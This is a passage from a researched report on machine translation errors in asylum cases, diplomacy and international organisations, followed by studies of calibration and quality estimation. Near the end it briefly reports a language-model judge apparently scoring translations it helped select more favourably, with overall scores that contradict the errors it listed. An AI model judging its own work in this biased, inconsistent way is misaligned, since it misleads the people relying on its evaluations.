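The court also rejected an argument that could have helped applicants with a translation problem. In older cases, it had required officials to check a list of signs of reliability, including whether the applicant seemed to understand the interpreter, before relying on a border interview. It held that the 2005 law had replaced this requirement. Officials may still consider those signs, but the law now presumes they can use a border interview, and an applicant who doubts the record has to say why.

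Singh's file contained four accounts: the border interview, a later interview about his fear of returning, the written application and the hearing. Suppose an applicant truthfully gives the same ten details in each of four accounts, and each detail has a 99% chance of being translated correctly. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are translated correctly is about 67% (0.99⁴⁰), so about one truthful applicant in three would seem to contradict themselves at least once. Many of these contradictions would be trivial. An error that appeared in the same form in all four accounts would create no contradiction and might never be noticed.

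Under the EU's 2024 Qualification Regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, applicants need not document every part of their account, but they must have made a genuine effort to support the claim, their statements must be "coherent and plausible", and officials must accept their general credibility. An earlier EU directive, in *Assessment of Applications for International Protection*, set nearly the same test. Unlike the US rule, neither text expressly allows an official to count a contradiction on a side issue against the applicant. A lawyer in Europe may therefore find it easier to argue that a wrong pronoun or date is too minor to matter, though an official can still decide that a contradiction makes the account incoherent.

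### The Afghan case

In the best-known case, an automated translation tool changed "I" to "we" in a Pashto-speaking woman's application for asylum in the US. The earliest account appears to be Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). The woman had said in her first interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to place other people with her. A US judge considered the discrepancy serious enough to reject the claim. Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages who was working with the woman in 2020, after the refusal, found the error when she went over the documents.

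The published accounts don't include the program's name or the woman's original words, so the cause of the error is unknown, but the software may have confused Pashto with Persian. The word "mā" means "we" in Dari and other forms of Persian, but in Pashto the same word, spelled the same way, is the form of "I" used in many sentences about the past, such as "I saw him". A system trained on much more Persian than Pashto could easily confuse the two meanings, and a statement about past persecution would contain the word many times.

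Later accounts differ on the language and the date. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (May 2023), a translator whose identity the programme concealed described a "recent" refusal with the same pronoun error, but in a Dari translation. Browning's law review article *The Automation of Deportation?* (2025) repeats the Dari version. Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that translates for migrants and asylum seekers, and the collective's own accounts vary too. Its *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* dates the refusal of an Afghan refugee to "the past year". *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, also by the collective, says that the software changed every "I" in the woman's statement to "we", and that she won her case after the collective's translators stepped in.

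The newsletter article *Machine Translation at the Border* differs most from the first report. In its version, the word "we" led officials to believe that several people had filed one application.

All these accounts trace back to one organisation and probably to one woman. There may have been two similar cases, or someone retelling a colleague's story may have confused Pashto with Dari. The Rest of World version is the most trustworthy because it is the earliest and names the translator who found the error.

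Current software might not make this mistake. Commercial systems translated Pashto into English fairly well in the 2025 tests on pandemic texts, but an average score is weak evidence that they would translate a particular pronoun correctly.

### Other reported errors

Most of the other published cases also come from Respond Crisis Translation. In 2023 its founder, Ariel Koren, told the news site Context that the collective had "countless examples" of errors such as wrong time frames, mixed-up pronouns and names translated as months of the year. The last error could happen with Asad, a common male name that is also a month in the Afghan calendar, from late July to late August. If a program translates the name as "August", the statement may omit a witness or include a date that the applicant never gave.

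In another of Koren's cases, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. Her account was incomplete rather than mistranslated, but adding the detail later could look like changing her story.

Errors occur even in Spanish. Browning describes a woman fleeing domestic violence who called her father "mi jefe", a colloquial expression that literally means "my boss". The software translated it literally, so her abuser appeared in the English text to be her employer rather than her father, and officials denied her asylum. Respond Crisis Translation reports that she, too, eventually won.

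The worst translation was in the asylum application of a Brazilian man whom the reports call Carlos. He fled after a gang murdered his son in front of him, and US authorities held him for six months in a detention centre in Calexico, California. He could not read or write, and he spoke a regional form of Portuguese. The staff, who spoke only English and Spanish, tried to help him with a translation tool. His application gave his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon", and described what he had suffered in a sentence that made little sense and included the words "TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON". An official could at least see that this text was wrong, whereas the mistranslations "we" and "my boss" read as normal English.

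This case also changed in retelling. According to *Machine Translation at the Border*, officials detained Carlos because of the mistranslation, but in Browning's account he was already in detention when the staff used the tool.

Muhammed Yaseen, a translator on Respond Crisis Translation's Afghan team, told Rest of World that the tools he had tried could not translate some specialised words, such as military ranks, or the terms for some relatives in Dari dialects. A rank can be important evidence for Afghans who fought alongside US forces. If a man is a captain in one document and a major in another, an official may doubt that he served at all. The point about ranks is often repeated, but Rest of World does not connect a wrong rank with any particular refusal.

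Bad translation can also stop people before they make an asylum claim. US Customs and Border Protection's app, CBP One, became the main way for asylum seekers to book an appointment at an official border crossing, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *CBP One’s obscene language errors create more barriers for asylum seekers*. Requests went straight to the authorities, without first passing through a lawyer or shelter that could catch mistakes. Leila Lorenzo, Respond Crisis Translation's policy director, told PBS News Hour that the group had received reports of mistranslated Haitian Creole in the app, which she attributed to relying on machine translation alone. The government stopped using CBP One for these appointments in January 2025.

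### The 40% figure

The only percentage in these reports, 40%, appears in two versions. In Rest of World, Yaseen predicted that if people relied on machines, "at least 40%" of decisions on refugees' asylum applications would be incorrect. Browning, citing a reprint of the Context story, writes that one of the collective's translators estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had problems with machine translation.

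The share of cases with a translation problem is different from the share decided wrongly because of one. If 40 of every 100 cases had a translation problem and one problem in ten changed the decision, four decisions would be wrong. Both versions may come from Yaseen, since they concern the same collective, refugees and year, but Browning doesn't name the translator.

The estimate that 40% of cases had problems is plausible. An asylum application can include hundreds of documents, and for every language except Spanish, most of the machine-translated sheets in the Seattle hospital study contained a significant error. But a crisis translator tends to see cases in which something has already gone wrong, and neither report gives a count of cases or defines a "problem". The figure suggests that someone who handled Afghan cases in the early 2020s often encountered such problems. It does not measure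 the error rate of any translation system or the rate of wrongful refusals.

Better figures on how often machine translation errors lead to asylum refusals have yet to appear. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* repeats the claim that asylum seekers who rely on machine translation often lose their cases because of the inconsistencies it creates. It gives no count, and the collective was still building a platform to track such refusals. The article presents a 2025 study, conducted with the research organisation Taraaz, in which eight linguists made 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the kinds of questions refugees ask. The answers were less accurate in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish than in English. That is a good reason to be careful with chatbots in these languages, but it doesn't show how often they mistranslate an asylum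 seeker's statement.

### What US agencies use

In 2019 ProPublica reported that an internal US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) manual told officers to use free online translation services to read refugees' foreign-language social media posts. The manual called these services "the most efficient approach" and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project had obtained it through a public records request.

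The manual covered only refugees joining a spouse or parent with refugee status. The US admitted 1,679 such people in 2017, about 3% of all refugees admitted that year. ProPublica could not establish whether officers used the same procedure for others. Rest of World later described the people affected as asylum applicants, which overstates the disclosure's relevance to asylum cases.

A draft review of one of USCIS's own pilot programmes had found that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for understanding social media posts. The agency said it would not refuse a refugee based on social media information alone. It acknowledged in the manual that the translation services might occasionally fail on dialect or slang, but left each officer, who might not know the language, to decide when to ask for an expert.

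ProPublica asked language professors to try Google Translate on casual tweets. In one, an Urdu speaker wrote about being spanked a lot and getting a lot of love from their parents, which Google Translate turned into "The beating is too big and the love is too windy."

Another part of the government told officers to rely on machine translation, but the immigration courts were more cautious. In June 2023 their director, David Neal, told judges that services such as Google Translate were not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements. Browning quotes his instruction that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings.

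CBP has an app for conversations, CBP Translate, which uses Google's translations, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*. Browning writes that it covers only English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, but PBS News Hour gave that list for a different app, CBP One, and Browning appears to have confused the two.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains migrants inside the US, has a newer tool for translating live conversations. While ICE was still developing it, Just Security reported that the Department of Homeland Security had decided that the tool did not affect people's rights, partly on the grounds that officers would not rely on it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. Just Security objected that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines, and that a migrant who misses a deadline may lose a right. The objection is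 persuasive, because an officer already using the tool will find it hard to stop when the conversation turns to something important.

The department released the 2025 edition of its public inventory of AI systems in January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop found that the department made heavy use in the inventory of a procedure for exempting systems that would otherwise count as high-impact. FedScoop also reported that ICE has since changed the entry for its live translation tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, from "pre-deployment" to "deployment", with a start date of June 2025. If that date is right, officers had already been using the tool for months when the inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

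For a migrant, the tool's accuracy in their own language matters more than its average accuracy. If ICE's tool resembles the Azure translator in the Seattle hospital study, it may translate fairly well for a Mexican detainee but very badly for a Somali one.

### A chatbot's offer in a witness letter

In a British case from October 2026, a judge discovered by chance that a chatbot had translated a piece of evidence. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes the case, AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department, an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Home Office's asylum decisions. A witness the tribunal called YR had written a letter confirming that the appellant belonged to Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. YR told Judge CJ Williams that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English.

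The judge noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or to give it "more neutral wording". Chatbots often close with an offer like this, and the judge asked YR whether he had used one to draft the letter. YR replied that he had written it himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. His daughter had then compared the two versions to check that the meaning was the same.

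Judge Williams called it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the appellant's solicitors, had to notice this. He also regretted that a witness who was due to testify had not provided a proper statement with a declaration of truth. He did not have to decide whether a ChatGPT translation deserves less weight, because Mr Lack, who challenged YR's evidence at the hearing, did not argue that it did, given that a person had been involved in the translation. Mr Lack argued instead that YR had described a deeper involvement in the movement than the appellant himself had.

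A translation can create that kind of discrepancy. If a chatbot turns "a known member" into "a distinguished member", a witness can seem to exaggerate. Nobody suggested that this happened here, and the daughter's comparison is some evidence against it. But the chatbot's offer was still in the letter after she and the solicitors had handled it, so neither check was thorough. If YR had deleted the offer, the tribunal would probably never have learned that ChatGPT was involved.

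Browning describes two Canadian cases in which using a translation app counted against couples whose marriages the authorities suspected were shams. In 2017, the tribunal took the use of the app as a sign that the partners could barely communicate. In 2018, it took it as a sign that the applicant had made too little effort to learn English. The accuracy of the translations was not the issue in either decision.

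The Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interview transcripts. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that 9% of summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 summaries the Home Office checked had failed. These figures measure the quality of summaries, not translations, but a faulty summary can also misrepresent what an applicant said.

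### Errors that nobody counts

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many asylum files contain machine translation. Most of the cases also reached the public through one organisation, which provides human translators and says they are losing their jobs to AI. Its reports may be accurate, but it looks for failures and has no reason to publicise files in which the software worked.

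Counting news reports would give a misleading total of cases. The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists five articles from September 2023, all apparently versions of the Context story. The entry's AI-generated summary also presents "wrongful denials" as fact, whereas Context reported critics' warnings that errors could lead to unfounded denials.

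Many errors must go unnoticed. A conversation through a phone app may leave no record of what the applicant said, so nobody can check the translation later. Applicants without a lawyer are the least likely to have the translation checked. Some errors may help an applicant by hiding a real contradiction, and the applicant has no reason to complain about those.

It may be unclear whether a known error affected the decision. The Fifth Circuit (2021), a US appeal court, considered the case of Donatien Pires Mpesse, a Cameroonian whom an immigration judge had disbelieved. It found that some of the inconsistencies held against him were not valid, but it could not tell whether the remaining ones would have led the judge to the same conclusion, so it sent the case back. The appeal judges had the whole file and could not settle this question, so readers can't settle it from a short news report. The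 best evidence that the errors mattered in the "we" and "mi jefe" cases is that both women reportedly won later, but a new hearing can also bring new evidence or a better lawyer.

The effect of a doubtful translation also depends on who has the burden of proof. ProPublica describes a 2017 case in which a highway patrol trooper in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a Mexican man for permission to search his car. A federal judge threw out the evidence from the search because the man had not fully understood the trooper. The government had to show that the man had consented, so doubt about the translation helped him. In an asylum case the applicant has the burden of proof, so the same doubt can lead to the claim being rejected.

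Researchers could measure the problem by drawing a random sample of closed asylum files and having qualified translators check every translated statement against the original. They could then count how many contradictions disappeared once the translations were corrected, and how many of those came from software rather than human interpreters. To estimate the effect on decisions, they could give some experienced judges the original files and others the corrected ones, without telling either group how the cases had ended.

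## Diplomatic incidents and the use of AI translation between states

At a summit, each leader normally brings an experienced interpreter, and several other people in the room may know both languages, so an error there is much more likely to be corrected than one in an asylum file. Reports on translation in diplomacy often mix these interpreters' mistakes with software errors on news channels and social media, and with diplomats' own use of software. The evidence for each is different, and the most famous mistakes predate translation software.

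### Interpreters at summits

In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed Open Skies, a plan for each side to fly over the other's territory to check that it was keeping arms agreements. They disagreed about whose aircraft to use. The Soviets held that the inspected country, the "verified party", should supply them. Gorbachev's interpreter, Igor Korchilov, said "verifying party" in English, which conceded the point to the Americans. According to NPR's *The pressures of being an interpreter at a high-stakes summit*, everyone in the Cabinet Room froze and turned to Korchilov, and Gorbachev quickly said, "No, no — I never said that." When Korchilov apologised afterwards, Bush made light of the error.

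The error lasted only seconds because the concession was unexpected and the man who had supposedly made it was there to deny it. Readers of a published statement usually don't have the speaker there to correct it. In 2017 a reporter asked a Chinese defence ministry spokesman about China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. Ku (2017), in *Language Matters*, translates his reply as saying that there was no "issue" with man-made islands. The ministry's own English version dropped the word "issue", and Reuters strengthened this to "no such thing as man-made islands". Sebastian Gorka, an official on the US National Security Council, then mocked China by pointing out that the islands are visible on Google Earth. Ku expected no meaningful damage to relations, but the mistranslation had reached the White House before anyone corrected it.

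Interpreters also depart from the original on purpose. At the opening of the 1987 Washington summit, Ronald Reagan called it a coming together "not of allies — but of adversaries". His interpreter, Dimitry Zarechnak, used the Russian word for "competitors" instead, because *protivniki*, "adversaries", sounds like a word for "disgusting". Gorbachev nodded slightly. Zarechnak was trying to convey how hostile Reagan meant to sound, and a literal translation would have sounded more hostile, although someone scoring the translation for adequacy might well mark the change as an error, and an interpreter who softens a president's words makes a decision that belongs to the president.

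### Names and places in public translations

On 10 February 2025, the English-language international service of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. Software translated the English captions into other languages in real time. Some of the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, by their Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands. An employee noticed phrases such as "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

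NHK blamed Google's AI translation and ended the whole subtitling service the same day. The Japan News lists nine languages and Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) gives ten, perhaps because Chinese has two scripts. The error involved a place name in Chinese, but viewers who relied on the Ukrainian or Vietnamese subtitles lost them too.

The translation was acceptable by ordinary standards. Most Chinese speakers call the islands "Diaoyu", so a bilingual rater could give the sentence full marks for adequacy and fluency. The problem was that a Japanese public broadcaster appeared to use the name preferred by the other claimant. NHK also had a recent reason to be nervous, because in August 2024 a Chinese newscaster working for it under contract had said on air that the islands were Chinese territory. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, apologised to the governing party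 (The Japan Times, 2024), and the communications ministry formally reprimanded the broadcaster, according to Jiji Press' *NHK Faces Administrative Guidance over Chinese Staffer's Remarks*.

After the subtitle error, Inaba said that NHK must urgently develop its own AI translation system. NHK could then fix the names of disputed places, but owning the system wouldn't guarantee accuracy in general. Canada's federal government has its own AI translator, GCTranslate, which made many errors in its first six months, according to MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026).

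Machine translation has also garbled leaders' names. In January 2020, while Xi Jinping was visiting Myanmar, Facebook's translation of Burmese posts into English gave his name as "Mr Shithole". Facebook apologised and fixed the problem. According to The Guardian's *Facebook blames 'technical error' for Xi Jinping offensive name translation gaffe*, the company said that its Burmese data did not contain Xi's name, so the system had guessed, and that similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same result. *President Shithole* (2020), a linguist's account on Language Log, suggests that the software fitted ordinary Burmese words to the spelling of the unfamiliar name. Xi and Myanmar's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, still signed dozens of agreements during the visit, according to Malay Mail's *Facebook apologises after vulgar translation of Chinese leader’s name* (2020).

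More recent errors are harder to spot. On 28 October 2026 Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted on X in Japanese that he had met Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman. X's automatic English translation instead named Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister who fled to India during an uprising in 2024. The tool also changed an online meeting with Kuwait's oil minister to one with Qatar's energy minister, and gave a wrong name in a post about the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to bdnews24.com's *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026).

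The cause of these errors is unknown, but Hasina governed for 15 years, so a system trained on text from that period would have had far more examples of her name beside "prime minister of Bangladesh" than of Rahman's. Facebook's translation of Xi's name was so absurd that readers could tell a machine had produced it, but "Sheikh Hasina" is a plausible name in a fluent sentence, so the minister is the obvious person to blame. Akazawa complained that Bangladeshis might think he didn't know who their prime minister was, and he publicly told readers that software was at fault. This was reasonable, since Gao and colleagues found that people blame a partner less when they believe software is translating, but he did it more than a week after the post about Rahman.

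Correct translations can also cause friction. X greatly expanded automatic translation earlier in 2026, so posts written for a domestic audience now reach foreign readers who didn't seek them out. In July, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online welcomed this change in *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026). It objected to the content of Japanese users' posts, which better software would only have made easier to read.

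### What can be known about closed talks

These software errors embarrassed a broadcaster, a social network and a minister, but none caused a negotiation to fail. They all occurred in public, where anyone who knew both languages could point them out. Closed talks leave much less evidence. Korchilov described his slip in a memoir in 1997, seven years after he made it, and a delegation that finds its software has mistranslated an offer has little reason to disclose it. Even a published record might not show whether a mistranslation or a real disagreement ended the talks. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that machine translation has done no harm. In the Welfare Diplomacy games, translations that reversed the meaning of "disarmament" were associated with poorer coordination, but the players were AI agents.

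Some of the tools for such talks are still in development. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a February 2026 Belfer Center panel at Harvard, where researchers presented a project on AI in negotiation that includes real-time transcription and translation. They wanted people to keep authority over the process. One of the researchers, Charlie Posniak, warned that a language model's fluent statements about world politics may be impossible to verify, and listed deliberate misrepresentation by the parties as an unsolved technical problem. Misrepresentation is also a problem for translation, because software that cleans up the wording of an evasive answer can make it seem direct.

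### The World Health Organization's test

The most detailed test of AI interpreting on diplomatic speech comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose departments had asked whether they could use AI interpreting at meetings with limited funds. For the *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), WHO's interpreting team took 18 speeches from the May 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of the organisation's six official languages. Wordly, a commercial service that uses a chain of separate programs, interpreted each speech into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations.

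WHO's language staff and two interpreting teachers marked each segment of one or two sentences as good (1), poor (0.5) or unacceptable (0). The pass mark was 75%. Scores ranged from 5% to 83% and averaged 46%, and only one interpretation, from English into French, passed. The graders also looked for "reputational risks", meaning anything that could make a speaker look ridiculous, damage WHO's image, cause political fallout or disrupt the meeting. They found one to nine in each interpretation.

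| What the speaker said | What came out |
|---|---|
| Hamas | "Ifer", a meaningless word, in Arabic; "the US" in the written transcript |
| Greece | "Chris" |
| Haiti | "Heidy" |
| Brunei Darussalam | "the brunette Russel" in Arabic |
| "Joy Bangla", a national slogan of Bangladesh | The name of the person chairing the meeting |
| Maternal mortality fell *by* about 70% | It fell *to* about 70%, in French and Russian |
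| Hepatitis | Ebola, in Arabic |

The mistake about maternal mortality is probably the hardest for a listener to catch, because a fall "by 70%" and a fall "to 70%" both sound sensible, though the second leaves more than twice as many deaths. According to the report, an interpreter who misses an unfamiliar president's name can say "the president" instead, whereas the software guessed.

Interpretations into English had the best average score, 51%, but also the most reputational risks, 46 across 15 speeches. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how likely an interpretation is to cause offence. Interpretations into Chinese averaged 40%. A gap like this between English and Chinese matters more in the UN system than in a company, because the General Assembly has asked for equal treatment of its official languages since 1987, as it recalls in *Pattern of conferences*.

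The team deliberately made the test hard by choosing speeches for their accents, figures, acronyms and interruptions, and half of the 18 speeches were very fast. Most of the graders also worked in the profession that the software might replace, and nearly all of them could compare the output with the original. Above all, the team didn't score human interpreters on the same speeches. Professionals would surely have done far better than 46%, but they might not have avoided every reputational risk under such a broad definition.

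Some of the results are out of date. Wordly sometimes began more than 32 seconds after the speaker and so missed the end of the speech, while Google's current model has an average delay of under five seconds. The trouble with names may last longer, since it affected Akazawa's posts in late 2026 even without the added difficulty of speech recognition.

### AI translation in international organisations

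WHO concluded that AI interpreting was not fit for meetings with outsiders, though staff may use it among themselves. The team recommended that someone who understands the languages be present even at these internal meetings. WHO's rules for written text are also stricter for external use. *External facing* (2026) requires WHO's translation team to review and approve AI translations of publications, official communications and documents for WHO's governing bodies. *Internal facing* (2026) allows staff to use approved AI tools for emails, training material and intranet pages, with a disclaimer if nobody has checked the result.

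The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, uses AI to translate its English web pages into Spanish and French, and it labels the translations. UNCTAD's *Use of artificial intelligence on this website* says that they are not official UN translations and that the English version remains the official one. In April 2026 the international police organisation INTERPOL advertised for a head of language services to move its main workflow from full translation to "AI-assisted revision", according to Slator's *INTERPOL Seeks Global Language Services Head to Lead AI Transition* (2026).

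The UN Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, said on 24 November 2026 that the organisation used AI in analysis and translation, "but always, always with a human in the loop". He also acknowledged that technology had led the UN to cut posts. In *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, Abdellaoui (2026) argues that having "a human in the loop" guarantees little. She is a staff representative in Geneva and a reviser, a senior translator who checks other people's work. According to her, the UN leaves retirees' posts unfilled and has raised productivity standards partly because it expects gains from technology, so each translator has less time to find subtle errors in fluent text. A new UN framework on AI in language services mentions the risk of "de-professionalization", but it is not binding and does not guarantee staffing levels.

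As a staff representative, Abdellaoui has an interest in the outcome, and she gives no error counts. But the financial pressure she describes is real. Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility* (2026) reports that the UN limited interpreting and document translation during its cash crisis in early 2026. Without AI, some meetings and documents may not be translated at all.

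Interpreters may also use AI translation without the organisers' knowledge. In *AI and Fraud in the Booth*, an interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations (2026) relays colleagues' accounts of two events where people hired to interpret read AI translations aloud from a screen. The colleagues had noticed long delays and repeated mistakes with names and places. These second-hand anecdotes don't name the events or indicate that they were diplomatic, and they can't show how common the practice is.

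### Why diplomatic text is hard to translate

Diplomats often write ambiguous sentences on purpose so that each government can sign the text and read it in its own way. After the 1967 war, the UN Security Council's Resolution 242 called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", which leaves open whether Israel had to withdraw from all of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". Governments and lawyers have argued about the difference ever since.

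Translation software handles deliberate ambiguity badly. Russian and Chinese have no articles, so a system translating from them into English must choose whether to add "the", much as it must choose "he" or "she" for a Dari pronoun, and the reader can't tell that there was a choice. Large language models may make the problem worse by spelling out implied meaning. The interpreters in the Taiwanese hospital study liked it when ChatGPT did this, but in a joint communiqué it could undo a compromise that took days to reach. Abdellaoui counts preserving "negotiated ambiguity" among the skills that UN translators build up over decades.

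News media can also remove an ambiguity when they translate a statement. In July 1945 the Japanese prime minister answered the Allied demand for surrender with *mokusatsu*, which can mean either to withhold comment or to treat with silent contempt. *'The deadliest error'* (Zanettin, 2016) examines how news media translated that statement and a 2005 speech by Iran's president, and argues that such choices help shape international relations.

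Translation software used in diplomacy needs to keep whichever name the speaker used for a disputed place, even when the target language has its own. A fixed list of names works for NHK, which always wants the Japanese name, but it would fail in talks between Japan and China. If a Chinese minister said "Diaoyu" and the software replaced it with "Senkaku", the Japanese side would hear the minister use Japan's name for the islands. That would seem like a concession, much like the one Korchilov invented by accident.

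Translation errors matter even more in treaties, because many treaties have several original texts. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each language version that the parties have authenticated is equally authoritative, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Lawyers presume that a term means the same in every version. If a comparison shows a difference that the usual rules of interpretation can't remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. Readers can check UNCTAD's French web pages against the English, but if a machine's error survives into the authenticated French text of a treaty, that text has the same authority as the English. The states involved then have to agree on a correction, which one of them may not want if the error favors it.

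## Experiments on warning users that a translation may be wrong

A person who cannot read a translation could still use it fairly safely if the software flagged doubtful sentences. The warnings would have to appear mainly on wrong translations, and people would have to respond to them sensibly. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with written text and with systems older than those of late 2026.

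### Calibration

A translation system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the translations it marks as 90% certain, 90% should be right. In symbols, for every confidence level c,

P(translation is right | stated confidence = c) = c

The usual measure of how far a system departs from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N translations into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

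ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ N) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

A system can be accurate and still have a poor score. Suppose it translates 1,000 sentences and gets 950 right:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 760 | 95% | 4 points |
| 70% | 200 | 190 | 95% | 25 points |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.082. A nurse who checked only the 200 doubtful sentences would find 10 of the 50 errors and miss the 40 in sentences marked 99% certain.

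A useful warning also has to separate wrong translations from right ones, and good calibration doesn't ensure that. If the system mistranslated 50 of 1,000 sentences and marked every sentence as 95% certain, its calibration error would be zero, but the nurse wouldn't know which 50 to check.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) measured both properties in two older open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. The models had translated English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and human annotators had marked the errors. The paper compared two internal signals with five ways of asking a model to rate its own words. The signals were the probability the model had given each token and entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. Internal signals can mislead, because they indicate uncertainty when a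 model splits its probability between "doctor" and "physician", even though both words are right.

Entropy was the best calibrated measure, with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06. The error was about 0.25 when the models rated each word with a number from 0 to 1, and about 0.1 when they used verbal ratings such as "fairly certain".

No method found many of the mistakes. The researchers scored error detection with F1, which is high only when a method catches most of the wrong words and raises few false alarms. Average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random guessing. A method that caught 17% of the wrong words, and was right in 17% of its flags, would score 0.17. Entropy scored only 0.13, so a well-calibrated signal can still be poor at finding errors.

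### Four ways to check a translation

Quality estimation, the method that scored the messages in the Welfare Diplomacy games, scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one. Developers train a network on translations that people have scored, and the network then scores new ones from the source text and the translation. Because the network learns to match ratings of overall quality, it can give a good score to a sentence with one disastrous mistranslation, such as "armament" for "disarmament".

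Error highlighting is a more detailed form of quality estimation that marks the words most likely to be wrong. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) notes that the best entries in a 2023 competition had F1 scores below 0.3. Even a more accurate system would highlight words the user can't read, and it couldn't mark an omission, which leaves no word to highlight.

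In back-translation, the user translates the output back into the original language and compares the result with the original text. This raises a false alarm if only the second translation contains an error. More dangerously, the second translation can restore the right word and hide an error in the first. Suppose a program translates "hold the kidney medicine" into Spanish with "sostenga", which means to hold it in the hand rather than stop taking it. The back-translation turns "sostenga" into "hold", and the doctor sees the same sentence they wrote.

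*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people booked a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Seeing back-translations greatly increased their confidence but did not improve the translations.

The fourth method uses questions and answers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe a program that first lists the facts in the source sentence and discards any that the sentence contradicts. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. If the source says to take the tablets for seven days and the back-translation says seven weeks, the question "How long should the patient take the tablets?" gets two different answers. The score is the average similarity of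 the N pairs of answers:

AskQE = (1 ÷ N) × Σ similarity(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

AskQE shows the user which fact has changed, which is more helpful than a score alone. But it can miss the same errors as back-translation. In the Spanish example, both versions say to "hold" the kidney medicine, so the answers match. Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is more likely to add errors than to hide them. That may be true in general, but it offers little protection against ambiguous words.

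AskQE worked much better on planted errors than on real ones. When GPT-4o inserted mistakes into correct translations, the average score was 0.815 for translations with misspellings and 0.496 for those with changes of meaning. With real mistakes in biomedical texts, the average was 0.736 for translations with the most trivial errors and 0.688 for those with critical ones.

The researchers also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each biomedical translation according to its score. Decisions based on AskQE matched those based on professional annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best rival method. However, a cruder rule with a threshold of five differing answers reached 74.19%. Each text had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule probably accepted nearly everything. AskQE's result may therefore be little better than trusting every translation.

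### Language models as judges

A general language model can also estimate translation quality when prompted to look for errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reports that this approach's good results come largely from high-resource languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that, for some languages and subjects, the models agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with one another. But agreement was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was particularly low for low-resource languages.

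The models were also poor at detecting translations in the wrong variant of a language, such as Iranian Farsi in place of Dari. Human raters struggled with low-resource languages too, which limits the data developers can use to train a better detector. Warnings are therefore likely to be least reliable in the languages where users need them most, such as Tigrinya and Somali.

It is less clear whether models favour their own work. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which describes a low-resource translation system, compared two language-model judges. In all 12 conditions tested, the judge that had helped to select the system's translations scored them 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than the other judge did. The paper treats this as self-preference, though the first judge may simply have been more lenient. A more basic problem was that in 96.4% of cases, the overall score a judge gave did not match the score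 implied by the errors it had listed, and the average difference was 16 points.

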